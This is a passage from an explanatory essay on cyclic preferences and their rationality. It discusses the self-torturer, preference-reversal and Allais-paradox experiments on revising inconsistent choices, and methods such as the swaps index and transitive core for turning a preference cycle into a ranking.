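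Broome distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and one can reasonably doubt that anyone can imagine a life long enough to make Temkin's example work. That answer doesn't help with Thoma's three flats, which involve nothing larger than a hundred square metres. If someone affirms that cycle, Broome has to insist that at least one of their comparisons is wrong, even though he may not be able to say which.

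### The self-torturer

The best-known defence of cyclic preferences is Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer. As Edward sets it out, a patient wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. He starts at 0, and each day he can move up one setting and receive £10,000, or stay where he is. In Quinn's version, the patient can never go back down.

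On the first day, moving up brings him £10,000 and he feels no different, so he prefers to do it. The same is true on every later day. After a thousand days he has £10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1000 over 999, but he prefers 0 to 1000. Nobody has tricked him, and each of his preferences seems sensible.

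Quinn thought that the patient should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he would prefer to go one setting higher when he got there. This is resolute choice again, and Gustafsson's objection applies to it. If the patient prefers the next setting, all things considered, he needs some reason to stop.

Chrisoula Andreou points out in *Choosing Well* (2023) that the patient can place each setting in a category, such as fine, bad or terrible, as well as compare settings with each other. She thinks his preferences between neighbouring settings can be cyclic without being irrational, but that it is irrational for him to end up with a terrible outcome when a fine one was available. He therefore has a reason to stop somewhere, although no particular setting is the last acceptable one. Her proposal is less helpful in the snack eater's case, since a hot dog, chocolate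 and popcorn probably all count as fine.

It is also doubtful that each extra step does the patient no harm. Gustafsson points out that people can indirectly detect a difference between cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. The same goes for the current. There must be a lowest setting that the patient can tell apart from 0. He can't tell the setting just below it from 0, so he could notice a difference between the two settings by comparing each with 0, though not by comparing them with each other.

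If every step adds a little pain and the pains add up, at least one of the thousand steps must do the patient more harm than £10,000 can make up for, because together they do him more harm than £10 million can make up for. He should refuse that step. But someone who sides with Quinn will deny that the harm of the whole series is the sum of the harms of its steps. If they are right, the patient's cyclic preferences could be a correct response to the settings themselves.

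### Fred's lunch and Sophie's degree

Peter Baumann, in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, thinks that only some preferences have to be transitive. He agrees that Kurt, who cares only about taste, is irrational if he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. But Baumann defends Fred, who cares about both taste and price, as rational. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca, because a $2 price difference barely matters to him but a $4 difference does.

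Baumann assigns numbers to Fred's comparisons. Each step up in quality is worth 0.3 to Fred, and each extra $2 in price subtracts only 0.001, so he prefers the better dish by 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses him 0.6 in taste, but saving $4 is worth 0.799, so he prefers the pizza by 0.199. Baumann argues that Fred can't do any better, so it can't be true that he ought to. He also argues that criticising Fred merely for violating transitivity assumes what is in dispute. By "rational" Baumann means only "not irrational", so he isn't claiming that Fred ought to have cyclic preferences.

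But Fred could do better if he reconsidered what a dollar is worth to him. Two increases of $2 count for 0.002 in total, while a single saving of $4 counts for about 400 times as much, and it is hard to think of a reason to weigh the same amount of money so differently. Uneven weighing is easier to justify when a large difference matters in its own right. For example, someone might hardly notice a commute that was ten minutes longer but would never see her children if it were an hour longer.

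In *Irrationality and Indecision*, Jan-Paul Sandmann (2023) is less concerned with whether people with cyclic preferences are irrational than with whether they can justify their choices to themselves. Sandmann describes a student, Sophie, who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose a degree only once, so nobody can charge her for a series of swaps that takes her back to where she started. She could consider only physics and political science and pick political science, but she would be ignoring philosophy, which she thinks is relevant. If she considers all three, she prefers another subject to whichever one she picks, so she can't justify her choice to herself. Sandmann calls this a justificatory impasse.

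Sophie could still reach a decision in several ways. She may think of mathematics and prefer it to all three degrees. She may learn that a philosophy degree includes classes on quantum theory, the subject that attracted her to physics, and come to prefer philosophy to both of the others. Or she may relax her standard for choosing. Gustafsson discusses a rule that lets her choose an option unless she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. She prefers political science to physics and physics to philosophy, but she doesn't prefer political science to philosophy, so the rule allows physics. It allows the other two degrees for the same reason. If she thinks hard about all these solutions and still rejects them, Sandmann regards her as truly undecided.

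He accepts that the snack eater may also be irrational. But if she has only one snack to choose and no vendor to trade with, his account fits her experience better than the money pump argument does.

### What consistency leaves open

Even someone who accepts that cyclic preferences are irrational might wonder why the snack eater should want to get rid of hers. Losing 30 cents is bad by her own standards, but she also regarded every trade that cost her the money as an improvement. If she combined those judgements, she would have to conclude that a hot dog with 30 cents gone is better than the same hot dog with nothing spent. By repeating the cycle, she could reach the same conclusion about a loss of any size, and she would then have no more reason to make her preferences consistent than to make them less consistent.

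She doesn't have to make all three trades, though. Other things being equal, she prefers more money to less, and this preference isn't part of the circle. If she compares her position before and after the three trades, she sees that she ends up with the same snack and less money, which is worse in one respect and better in none. That is a good reason to avoid making all three trades, but a weaker reason to change her preferences, because she might avoid the loss just by refusing to deal with the vendor. And if she enjoys swapping snacks, she may think the trades are worth the 30 cents.

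Suppose she does decide to become consistent. In the series of offers where the vendor asks for his fee first, reversing any one of her three preferences is enough to save her money:

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first | What she does | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn over hot dog | Hot dog, chocolate, popcorn | Refuses every offer | Hot dog |
| Chocolate over popcorn | Popcorn, hot dog, chocolate | Refuses the fee and the chocolate, takes the popcorn | Popcorn |
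| Hot dog over chocolate | Chocolate, popcorn, hot dog | Refuses the fee, takes the chocolate | Chocolate |

She pays nothing in any of these cases, so the money pump gives her no reason to choose one change over another. Broome's argument doesn't either, because it implies only that at least one of her judgements is false, not which one.

Neither argument even requires her to change her preferences as little as possible. There are 13 complete and transitive ways to rank three snacks if we allow ties, including a three-way tie. Any of them would protect her from the vendor, even the three that reverse two of her preferences and keep only one. A method for turning a cycle into a ranking therefore needs some principle besides consistency. Thoma relies on this limit of consistency in questioning whether an inconsistent person has true preferences to uncover. If a friend told the snack eater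 that rationality required her to put the hot dog first, he would be adding a preference of his own.

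## Preferences that depend on the question, and what people revise

The snack eater's friend could try to get a ranking from her, without adding a preference of his own, by asking how much money each snack is worth to her. Prices are numbers, so her answers couldn't form a cycle. But people's prices often contradict their choices, even when there are only two options.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

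The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a smaller chance of a large prize. In a typical pair from this line of research, the safer bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payouts are almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85.

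People chose one bet from each pair and, separately, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safer bet but asked more for the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result, which they suspected came from careless answers or poor incentives. When they paid people according to their answers, those who chose the safer bet still put a higher price on the riskier one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when pay didn't depend on the answers. People who chose the riskier bet put a higher price on the safer one only about 13 per cent of the time, so random slips can't be the whole explanation.

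A preference reversal looks like a preference cycle. Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6. If her prices are accurate, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the riskier bet to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. But her prices may not match what she would choose. To tell these explanations apart, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman in 1990 also had people choose between each bet and a sum of money between their two prices, such as $5 in this example.

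| $5 or the safer bet | $5 or the riskier bet | What explains the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Riskier bet | Her choices form a cycle | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | She priced the riskier bet too high | 66% |
| Safer bet | Riskier bet | She priced the safer bet too low | 6% |
| Safer bet | $5 | Both prices were wrong | 18% |

"Too high" and "too low" here mean only that the price disagrees with her choices. About nine in ten reversals came from this disagreement, and most of those involved overpricing the riskier bet. Tversky and his colleagues suggested that when people answer in dollars, they give more weight to amounts already given in dollars, so the large prize affects their prices more than their choices.

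So the friend can't assume that the snack eater's prices are a neutral measure of what she prefers. They would give him a consistent ranking, but that ranking might put chocolate above a hot dog even though she would choose the hot dog every time.

### Mugs, and preferences made on the spot

Even two ways of asking what something is worth can give different answers. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. The researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. The usual explanation is that sellers think about losing the mug while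 choosers think about gaining one, and losses have more psychological impact than equal gains.

No student answered both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned students to groups at random, so a typical student would probably have given a very different value if asked the other question. Being told that you already own a mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. As Infante and colleagues point out, though, we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

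Many psychologists conclude from such results that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (Hill, 2008) opens with a story that Tversky and Thaler used to explain the idea. Three baseball umpires discuss how they judge pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences are constructed, a student who puts a price on a mug is like the third umpire.

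Hill argues that people often have no complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this can be rational. But she thinks it is fair to call some effects of wording irrational, such as when someone favours a treatment described as curing 80 per cent of patients over an identical one described as failing to cure 20 per cent.

Not all preferences are constructed in this way. Infante and colleagues mention households that choose among energy suppliers offering exactly the same product and often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would deny that these households already wanted to pay less and got lost in complicated tariffs. No similar existing desire determines what a mug is worth to a student. But even a preference that someone forms on the spot can draw on desires she already had. The snack eater liked sweet and filling food before anyone asked her to compare chocolate with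 a hot dog.

### Savage changes his mind

If a person's answer depends on the question, an observer could show her both answers and see which one she stands by. Leonard Savage did this to himself with the Allais paradox. Like many people, he had preferred the certain $500,000 (Gamble 1 below) to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which expected utility theory rules out. He then imagined all four gambles as prizes in a lottery with 100 tickets:

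| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

If one of the last 89 tickets wins, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided that if he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, he should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He kept his preference for the certain $500,000 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him as saying, "I have corrected an error."

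Someone else could study the same table and keep their original choices. Gamble 1 is the only option that guarantees a prize, so a person who values certainty for its own sake has a reason to treat it differently. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They had 29 people make hypothetical choices of this kind and consider arguments about the principle behind Savage's change of mind. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), people continued to violate the principle even after reading explicit arguments for it. In 2024 and 2025, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse published experiments that met modern standards, and their participants also often stood by their choices.

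In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and used response times to infer what they preferred. Allais's pattern was still quite common in the inferred preferences, so it is unlikely that people were merely making random mistakes. But Savage's original preferences might have passed the same test, and he later gave one of them up.

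### A second look at retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tested whether people revise inconsistent choices. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same investments appeared in several forms, for instance as a series of gambles at different ages and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. When a student answered two equivalent questions differently, the researchers showed her both answers together, asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently, and let her change her answers. If her choices among several investments formed a cycle, they invited her to rank the investments, but she could decline.

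Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. They revised inconsistent answers 46 per cent of the time. Between their first answers and the end of the second session, violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 per cent of the possible number to 5.3 per cent, and other inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent to 8.4 per cent. The only kind of inconsistency that didn't become rarer was choosing differently when the screen showed, greyed out, things that could have happened earlier but hadn't.

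The fall in cycles is weaker evidence than it seems that students recognised a mistake. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so any student who agreed to rank the investments became transitive, even if she was just following the instructions.

Students might have revised their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also showed students some pairs of answers that already matched. Students changed only 1.9 per cent of these, so they weren't changing answers at random. But a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left matching answers alone, so this comparison doesn't rule out social pressure.

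The researchers found no sign that revising made students bolder or more cautious on average, though their estimates were imprecise. They estimated that random variation in the answers fell by 70 per cent, assuming that each student's preferences fit a simple version of expected utility theory.

### Adopting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck looked for mistakes differently, by first asking 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a person chose A over B and B over C, A would automatically be chosen over C for her. Each person could have the rule applied or choose for herself, and her decision could affect what she earned.

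Everyone then chose among real lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. When a person's choices conflicted with a rule she had adopted, the researchers showed her the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

The researchers also offered the reverse of each rule, to find out whether people would go along with any rule. Reversed transitivity requires you to choose C over A if you choose A over B and B over C, which is the kind of cycle the snack eater has. Eighty-three per cent of people adopted transitivity and 11 per cent adopted its reverse.

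Adopting a rule did not make people follow it. Among those who adopted transitivity, 43 per cent violated it at least once. Across all six rules, people broke a rule they had adopted 30 per cent of the time and one they had declined 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They resolved the conflicts as follows:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
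|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

Allais's choices violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

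The results for transitivity are the clearest. When people's choices conflicted with transitivity, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices to fit it. They never did that when their choices conflicted with reversed transitivity, and half the time they dropped the rule and kept their choices. In about another quarter of these conflicts, they changed their choices but either dropped the rule too or still broke it. If people revised only to obey whatever rule they were shown, they would have changed their choices to fit reversed transitivity too. The evidence is limited, though, because the 22 conflicts with reversed transitivity came from about a dozen people at most.

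When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of the experiment online with 500 people, however, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31 per cent as well. It is hard to argue that the changes towards independence corrected mistakes when participants were just as willing to move towards a rule that makes no sense.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with many violations didn't count for more. They found that people revised towards the real rule more than towards its reverse for only two rules. One was transitivity, and the other was that your choice from three options should stay the same if an option you didn't choose is removed. They confirmed the result for the second rule in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effect was smaller. They did not repeat the test for transitivity,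 because too few people adopt its reverse.

They conclude there is no evidence that people regard violations of the other four rules as mistakes, but this partly reflects a lack of data. One of the four requires a person to make the same choice whenever she faces the same pair. People changed their choices to fit that rule in 79 per cent of 52 conflicts, but there were only seven conflicts with the reverse rule for comparison. Some of the other rules involve mixing lotteries, and people may not have understood how their choices broke those rules.

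### People who stand by their violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought that the absurd reversed rules had made the real ones look better, and that nothing in the earlier experiment had reminded people why they might want to break a rule. So they dropped the reversed rules and called the others "choice assistants". For most participants, they also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. One set looked like this:

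| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose B over A to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She may then choose C over B to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Her choices form a cycle, and she can give a reason for each one.

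The researchers let all 237 participants in the main experiment revise, including those who had declined a rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up declining and still breaking it. By this standard, 73 per cent of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional. The figure was 83 per cent among another 112 people who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, so the format doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

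Differences in which participants were counted explain much more of the gap between the studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had adopted the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73 to 43 per cent.

Leaving out everyone who declined a rule makes rejection look rarer, but many of the violations classed as "intentional" may not have been rejections. In about 70 per cent of them, across all the rules, the person had declined the rule at the start and gave the same answer at the end. She may have rejected the rule or just wanted to make her own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for her.

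### What a revision shows about the earlier preference

Whether people agree with a rule can also depend on how they are asked. In Ohio, where transitivity appeared alongside absurd rules, 83 per cent of people adopted it, compared with 68 per cent in Bonn, where it didn't. The figures were 82 and 40 per cent for another principle, which says that if two lotteries share a prize, replacing it with the same new prize in both shouldn't change which lottery you prefer. The studies differed in other ways, so the presentation may not explain the whole gap. But if a student's price for a mug is too unstable to be her true valuation, her agreement with a rule shown as a row of coloured circles can't automatically take priority over her choices.

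It is also hard to tell why some people leave a conflict in place. Some may have understood it and decided that both answers were right. The dieter who orders no candy and then eats some a week later could say this, if she thinks planning and snacking call for different judgements. Others were probably tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people had to pay a dollar to make their own choice, they left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

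More reflective people do not always side with the theory either. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. However, Herweg and colleagues report that when researchers let people revisit their choices without mentioning any rule, the choices generally become more consistent with expected utility theory. Pressure from the experimenter is a less plausible explanation for this result.

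Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she fully understood the rule and her own choices. This definition is reasonable, but it describes what she would think later and doesn't imply that she already had the corrected preference when she first chose.

Suppose the friend shows the snack eater her three preferences side by side, and she decides that she was wrong to prefer popcorn to a hot dog. She may have realised that she never liked popcorn much and had been distracted by the calorie count on the packet. In that case, her original choice misrepresented what she valued at the time. Or she may have had no settled view about popcorn and hot dogs until now, in which case her original choice didn't misrepresent anything. She may also dislike being inconsistent and have given up whichever preference she held least firmly. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's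 participants described doing something similar. The choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and the participant switched them all to what the rule would pick.

The friend would see the same revision in all three cases. He could learn more by asking her why she changed her mind. If she talks about the taste of popcorn, she has probably found a reason to prefer the hot dog, but if she mentions only that her preferences formed a circle, she might have been just as willing to reverse one of the other two. He could also wait a month and offer her the popcorn and the hot dog again, without reminding her of her decision.

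## Turning a cycle into a ranking

The snack eater may look at her three preferences together and keep them all. Her friend could still try to work out a ranking for her, using one of several methods from economics and statistics. Each method adds its own principle to the requirement of consistency, and they differ even on which snack she likes best.

### Overruling as few choices as possible

The friend could look for the ranking that contradicts her choices least. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, do this with a measure they call the swaps index. For each choice she made, they count the options on the menu that a proposed ranking puts above the one she took. These are the options that would have to change places with her choice to make it the best on the menu. The total for a ranking R is

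Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that R puts above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of her choices in which the menu was A and she took a. The friend adopts the ranking with the lowest total, and that total is the swaps index. It is zero only if a single ranking explains everything she chose.

Suppose she chooses once from each pair of snacks. Of the six rankings without ties, three contradict one choice each, for a total of 1/3, and the other three contradict two each. So the method rules out the second three, but it doesn't determine which of the first three is best.

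To break the tie, the friend offers her all three snacks at once. She has no best option, but she takes the chocolate.

| Ranking, best first | Pair choices it contradicts | Snacks it puts above chocolate | Total swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, popcorn, hot dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot dog, chocolate, popcorn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chocolate, hot dog, popcorn | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Popcorn, hot dog, chocolate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
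| Popcorn, chocolate, hot dog | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hot dog, popcorn, chocolate | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The winning ranking is chocolate, popcorn, hot dog. Its index is 1/4 because it overrules one of her four choices, the hot dog over chocolate. If she had taken the hot dog from the three, the winning ranking would have been hot dog, chocolate, popcorn, and if she had taken the popcorn, it would have been popcorn, hot dog, chocolate. So the whole ranking depends on her choice from the three, which she had no good way of making.

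The ranking also depends on how often she meets each menu. Suppose that over a year she chooses a hot dog over chocolate 48 times, chocolate over popcorn 48 times, popcorn over a hot dog twice, and chocolate from all three twice. Apesteguia and Ballester discuss an example with this structure. Putting the hot dog first, then chocolate, then popcorn now takes four swaps in 100 choices, while the previous winning ranking takes 48. The hot dog moves from last place to first, although she still makes the same choice from every menu. She has never taken a hot dog when popcorn was available, but the new ranking puts the hot dog two places above popcorn.

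Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the index finds a person's true ranking, if she has one, as long as she chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse across all the menus that contain both. Several common models of random error meet this condition, but a person who overlooks some of the options may not. Lu and Netzer, who extended the index to ordinary consumer purchases, also found that some models of error meet the condition they need and others violate it. The snack eater's original four choices narrowly fail Apesteguia and Ballester's condition. If chocolate were her favourite, she should have taken it more often than the hot dog when both were on offer, but she took each once.

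### Fitting utilities to the strength of her preferences

Counting reversals leaves out how strongly a person holds each preference. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that uses this information. The method was designed for large collections of ratings, such as viewers' scores for films, but it also works for one person's preferences.

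Suppose she prefers a hot dog to chocolate with strength 3, chocolate to popcorn with strength 2, and popcorn to a hot dog with strength 1. No utilities can match these figures, so the friend looks for the ones that come closest, by minimising

(u(hot dog) − u(chocolate) − 3)² + (u(chocolate) − u(popcorn) − 2)² + (u(popcorn) − u(hot dog) − 1)².

Only the differences between utilities matter, so he can choose utilities that add up to zero. Since she has compared every pair, he can find each snack's utility by adding its leads over the other snacks, subtracting its deficits, and dividing by three. The hot dog leads chocolate by 3 and trails popcorn by 1, so its utility is 2/3. Chocolate leads popcorn by 2 and trails the hot dog by 3, so its utility is −1/3. Popcorn leads the hot dog by 1 and trails chocolate by 2, so its utility is also −1/3. The hot dog therefore ranks first, and the other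 two tie.

| Preference | Strength | Difference in utility | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog over chocolate | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chocolate over popcorn | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Popcorn over hot dog | 1 | −1 | 2 |

This way of splitting up the strengths is a simple case of the Hodge decomposition from geometry. One part of each strength reflects a difference in utility, and the remainder is 2 at every step round the cycle. The squares of the strengths add up to 14 and the squares of the remainders to 12, so the cycle accounts for 12/14, or about 86 per cent, of the total. Jiang and colleagues use this share to test whether the ranking is reliable. When it is large, they conclude that no reasonable overall ranking exists, but they stress that the cycle need not be an error.

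The friend should take that warning seriously, because the utilities misrepresent two of her three preferences. She prefers chocolate to popcorn, but they have equal utility, and she prefers popcorn to a hot dog, but the hot dog has higher utility. He could have contradicted her less by reversing only her weakest preference, which would give the ranking hot dog, chocolate, popcorn.

Changing the strength of one preference can also change the ranking of a different pair of options. If her preference for a hot dog over chocolate had strength 4 instead of 3, the utilities would be 1 for the hot dog, −1/3 for popcorn and −2/3 for chocolate. Popcorn would then rank above chocolate, although her comparison of those two hasn't changed.

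If all three preferences are equally strong, every snack gets a utility of zero and the cycle accounts for all of the squared strength. A friend who relied on this result would conclude that she doesn't mind which snack she eats, although she would say that she does.

He also needs a way to measure the strength of her preferences. He could ask what she would pay for each swap, but people's valuations often depend on how they're asked. And a remainder doesn't always indicate a preference cycle. If she preferred the hot dog to chocolate, chocolate to popcorn, and the hot dog to popcorn, each with a strength of 1, a ninth of the squared strength would still be left over. Her ranking would be transitive, but the strengths wouldn't add up, because two steps of 1 should make a difference of 2 between the hot dog and popcorn.

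### Keeping only what her choices never contradict

A more cautious friend would leave some snacks unranked. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, which they call unambiguous choice.

With her choices from the three pairs alone, the friend would simply get the cycle back. Her choice of chocolate from all three breaks it:

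- Chocolate ranks above popcorn, because she took popcorn only when there was no chocolate.
- Popcorn ranks above the hot dog, because she took the hot dog only when there was no popcorn.
- The hot dog and chocolate are unranked, because she took each of them once when the other was available.

A choice from the full menu always breaks the cycle, because no snack can rank above the one she takes. More generally, Bouacida and Martin (2017) note in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* that unambiguous choice never has cycles when the observer has seen a choice from every possible menu.

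But Bernheim and Rangel's criterion isn't always transitive. It ranks chocolate above popcorn and popcorn above the hot dog. If the friend inferred that chocolate ranks above the hot dog, his ranking would match the swaps index but contradict her direct choice between the two. Bernheim and Rangel designed their criterion never to overrule a choice, so it leaves chocolate and the hot dog unranked.

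A different choice could easily have left a different pair unranked. If she had taken the hot dog from the three, chocolate and popcorn would have kept their order and the hot dog would have ranked above chocolate, but popcorn and the hot dog would have been unranked against each other. If she chose from all three on several days and took each snack at least once, he could not rank any of them.

### Checking each preference against a third snack

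Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a person's preferences between pairs and keeps only those that fit with her other preferences. In the transitive core, x is at least as good as y exactly when both of these conditions hold for every option z:

- if she weakly prefers z to x, she also weakly prefers z to y
- if she weakly prefers y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z

To test her preference for a hot dog over chocolate, the friend lets z be popcorn. She prefers popcorn to a hot dog, so the first condition requires her to weakly prefer popcorn to chocolate. But she prefers chocolate to popcorn, so the core does not rank the hot dog above chocolate. Her preference for chocolate over popcorn fails in the same way when z is the hot dog, and her preference for popcorn over the hot dog fails when z is chocolate, so the core does not rank any of the three snacks above another.

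Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, and two of them explain why it leaves the snacks unranked. One is that the rule should not depend on what the options are called. The other is that it should rank x at least as high as y only if the person weakly prefers x to y. Each snack has the same position in her cycle, so a rule that kept her preference for a hot dog over chocolate would also have to keep the other two. Since its rankings must be transitive, it would then rank the hot dog above popcorn, although she prefers popcorn. An observer who knows only her three preferences therefore has to favour one snack arbitrarily, contradict her, or leave the snacks unranked.

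The core can give a different answer if the friend includes her choice from all three snacks, as Apesteguia and Ballester do in their example. She chose the hot dog over chocolate when offered only those two, but chose chocolate from the full menu, so the friend records her as indifferent between them. She still prefers chocolate to popcorn and popcorn to a hot dog. The core then ranks chocolate above the hot dog, because popcorn beats the hot dog but not chocolate, and it leaves popcorn unranked against both. Unambiguous choice instead ranks popcorn below chocolate and above the hot dog, and leaves those two unranked against each other.

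### Comparing the answers

| Method | Equal preferences between pairs | With more information |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps index | Three rankings tie | If she takes chocolate from all three: chocolate, popcorn, hot dog |
| Least squares | All three snacks tie | With strengths 3, 2 and 1: hot dog first, chocolate and popcorn tied |
| Unambiguous choice | The original cycle | If she takes chocolate from all three: chocolate above popcorn, popcorn above hot dog, no ranking of hot dog and chocolate |
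| Transitive core | Nothing ranked | If she takes chocolate from all three: chocolate above hot dog, popcorn unranked |

The friends disagree partly because they use different information, but she could easily have supplied all of it. She might report strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and also choose chocolate from the full menu. One friend would still tell her that she likes hot dogs best, and another that she likes chocolate best.

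To accept either answer, she would have to accept a principle she has never considered. The swaps index treats every reversal as equally bad and gives more weight to menus she meets more often. Least squares assumes that she can measure all her preferences on one scale, and that several small misfits are better than one large one. Unambiguous choice treats her choice from three snacks as evidence against her choice from two. The transitive core sets aside a preference between two snacks because of a third that isn't on offer.

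She might accept one of these principles if someone explained it to her. If she thinks that she judges best with everything in front of her, and that she took the chocolate for a good reason, she has grounds for putting chocolate first. But those grounds come from her view of her own choices, which the friend can only learn by asking.

He could also give up on a ranking. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, represents a consumer's preferences by a function r(x, y) that gives the strength of preference for x over y. For the snack eater, r(hot dog, chocolate) is 3, r(chocolate, popcorn) is 2 and r(popcorn, hot dog) is 1. If she had utilities that matched these strengths, r(x, y) would equal u(x) − u(y), but r doesn't require such utilities. Youmbi argues that economists can use such functions to estimate how a policy affects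 consumers without assuming transitive preferences. Because the function keeps all three of her preferences, the friend can't use it to choose a snack when all three are available.

### When a ranking is still useful

A corrected ranking is easier to defend when a person's choices are already nearly consistent. Suppose the snack eater chooses 100 times from each pair. She always takes the hot dog over chocolate and chocolate over popcorn, and she takes the hot dog over popcorn 99 times out of 100. The ranking hot dog, chocolate, popcorn contradicts one of her 300 choices, and every other ranking contradicts at least 101. Unless something explains the one odd choice, the friend can reasonably treat it as a slip.

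The cautious methods can do worse here. Under unambiguous choice, the single odd choice leaves popcorn and the hot dog unranked. Nishimura treats someone who sometimes takes one option and sometimes the other as indifferent between them. If the friend does the same, the only ranking in the transitive core is the hot dog above popcorn, and the two preferences that she has shown 200 times without exception are dropped.

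A single odd preference disrupts the core less when there are more options. The person who ranks 102 numbered shapes prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, except that she prefers 0 to 101. The core keeps her order for shapes 1 to 100 and leaves only 0 and 101 unranked. The swaps index reverses the odd preference and restores the full order. Either result is a fair summary of her preferences.

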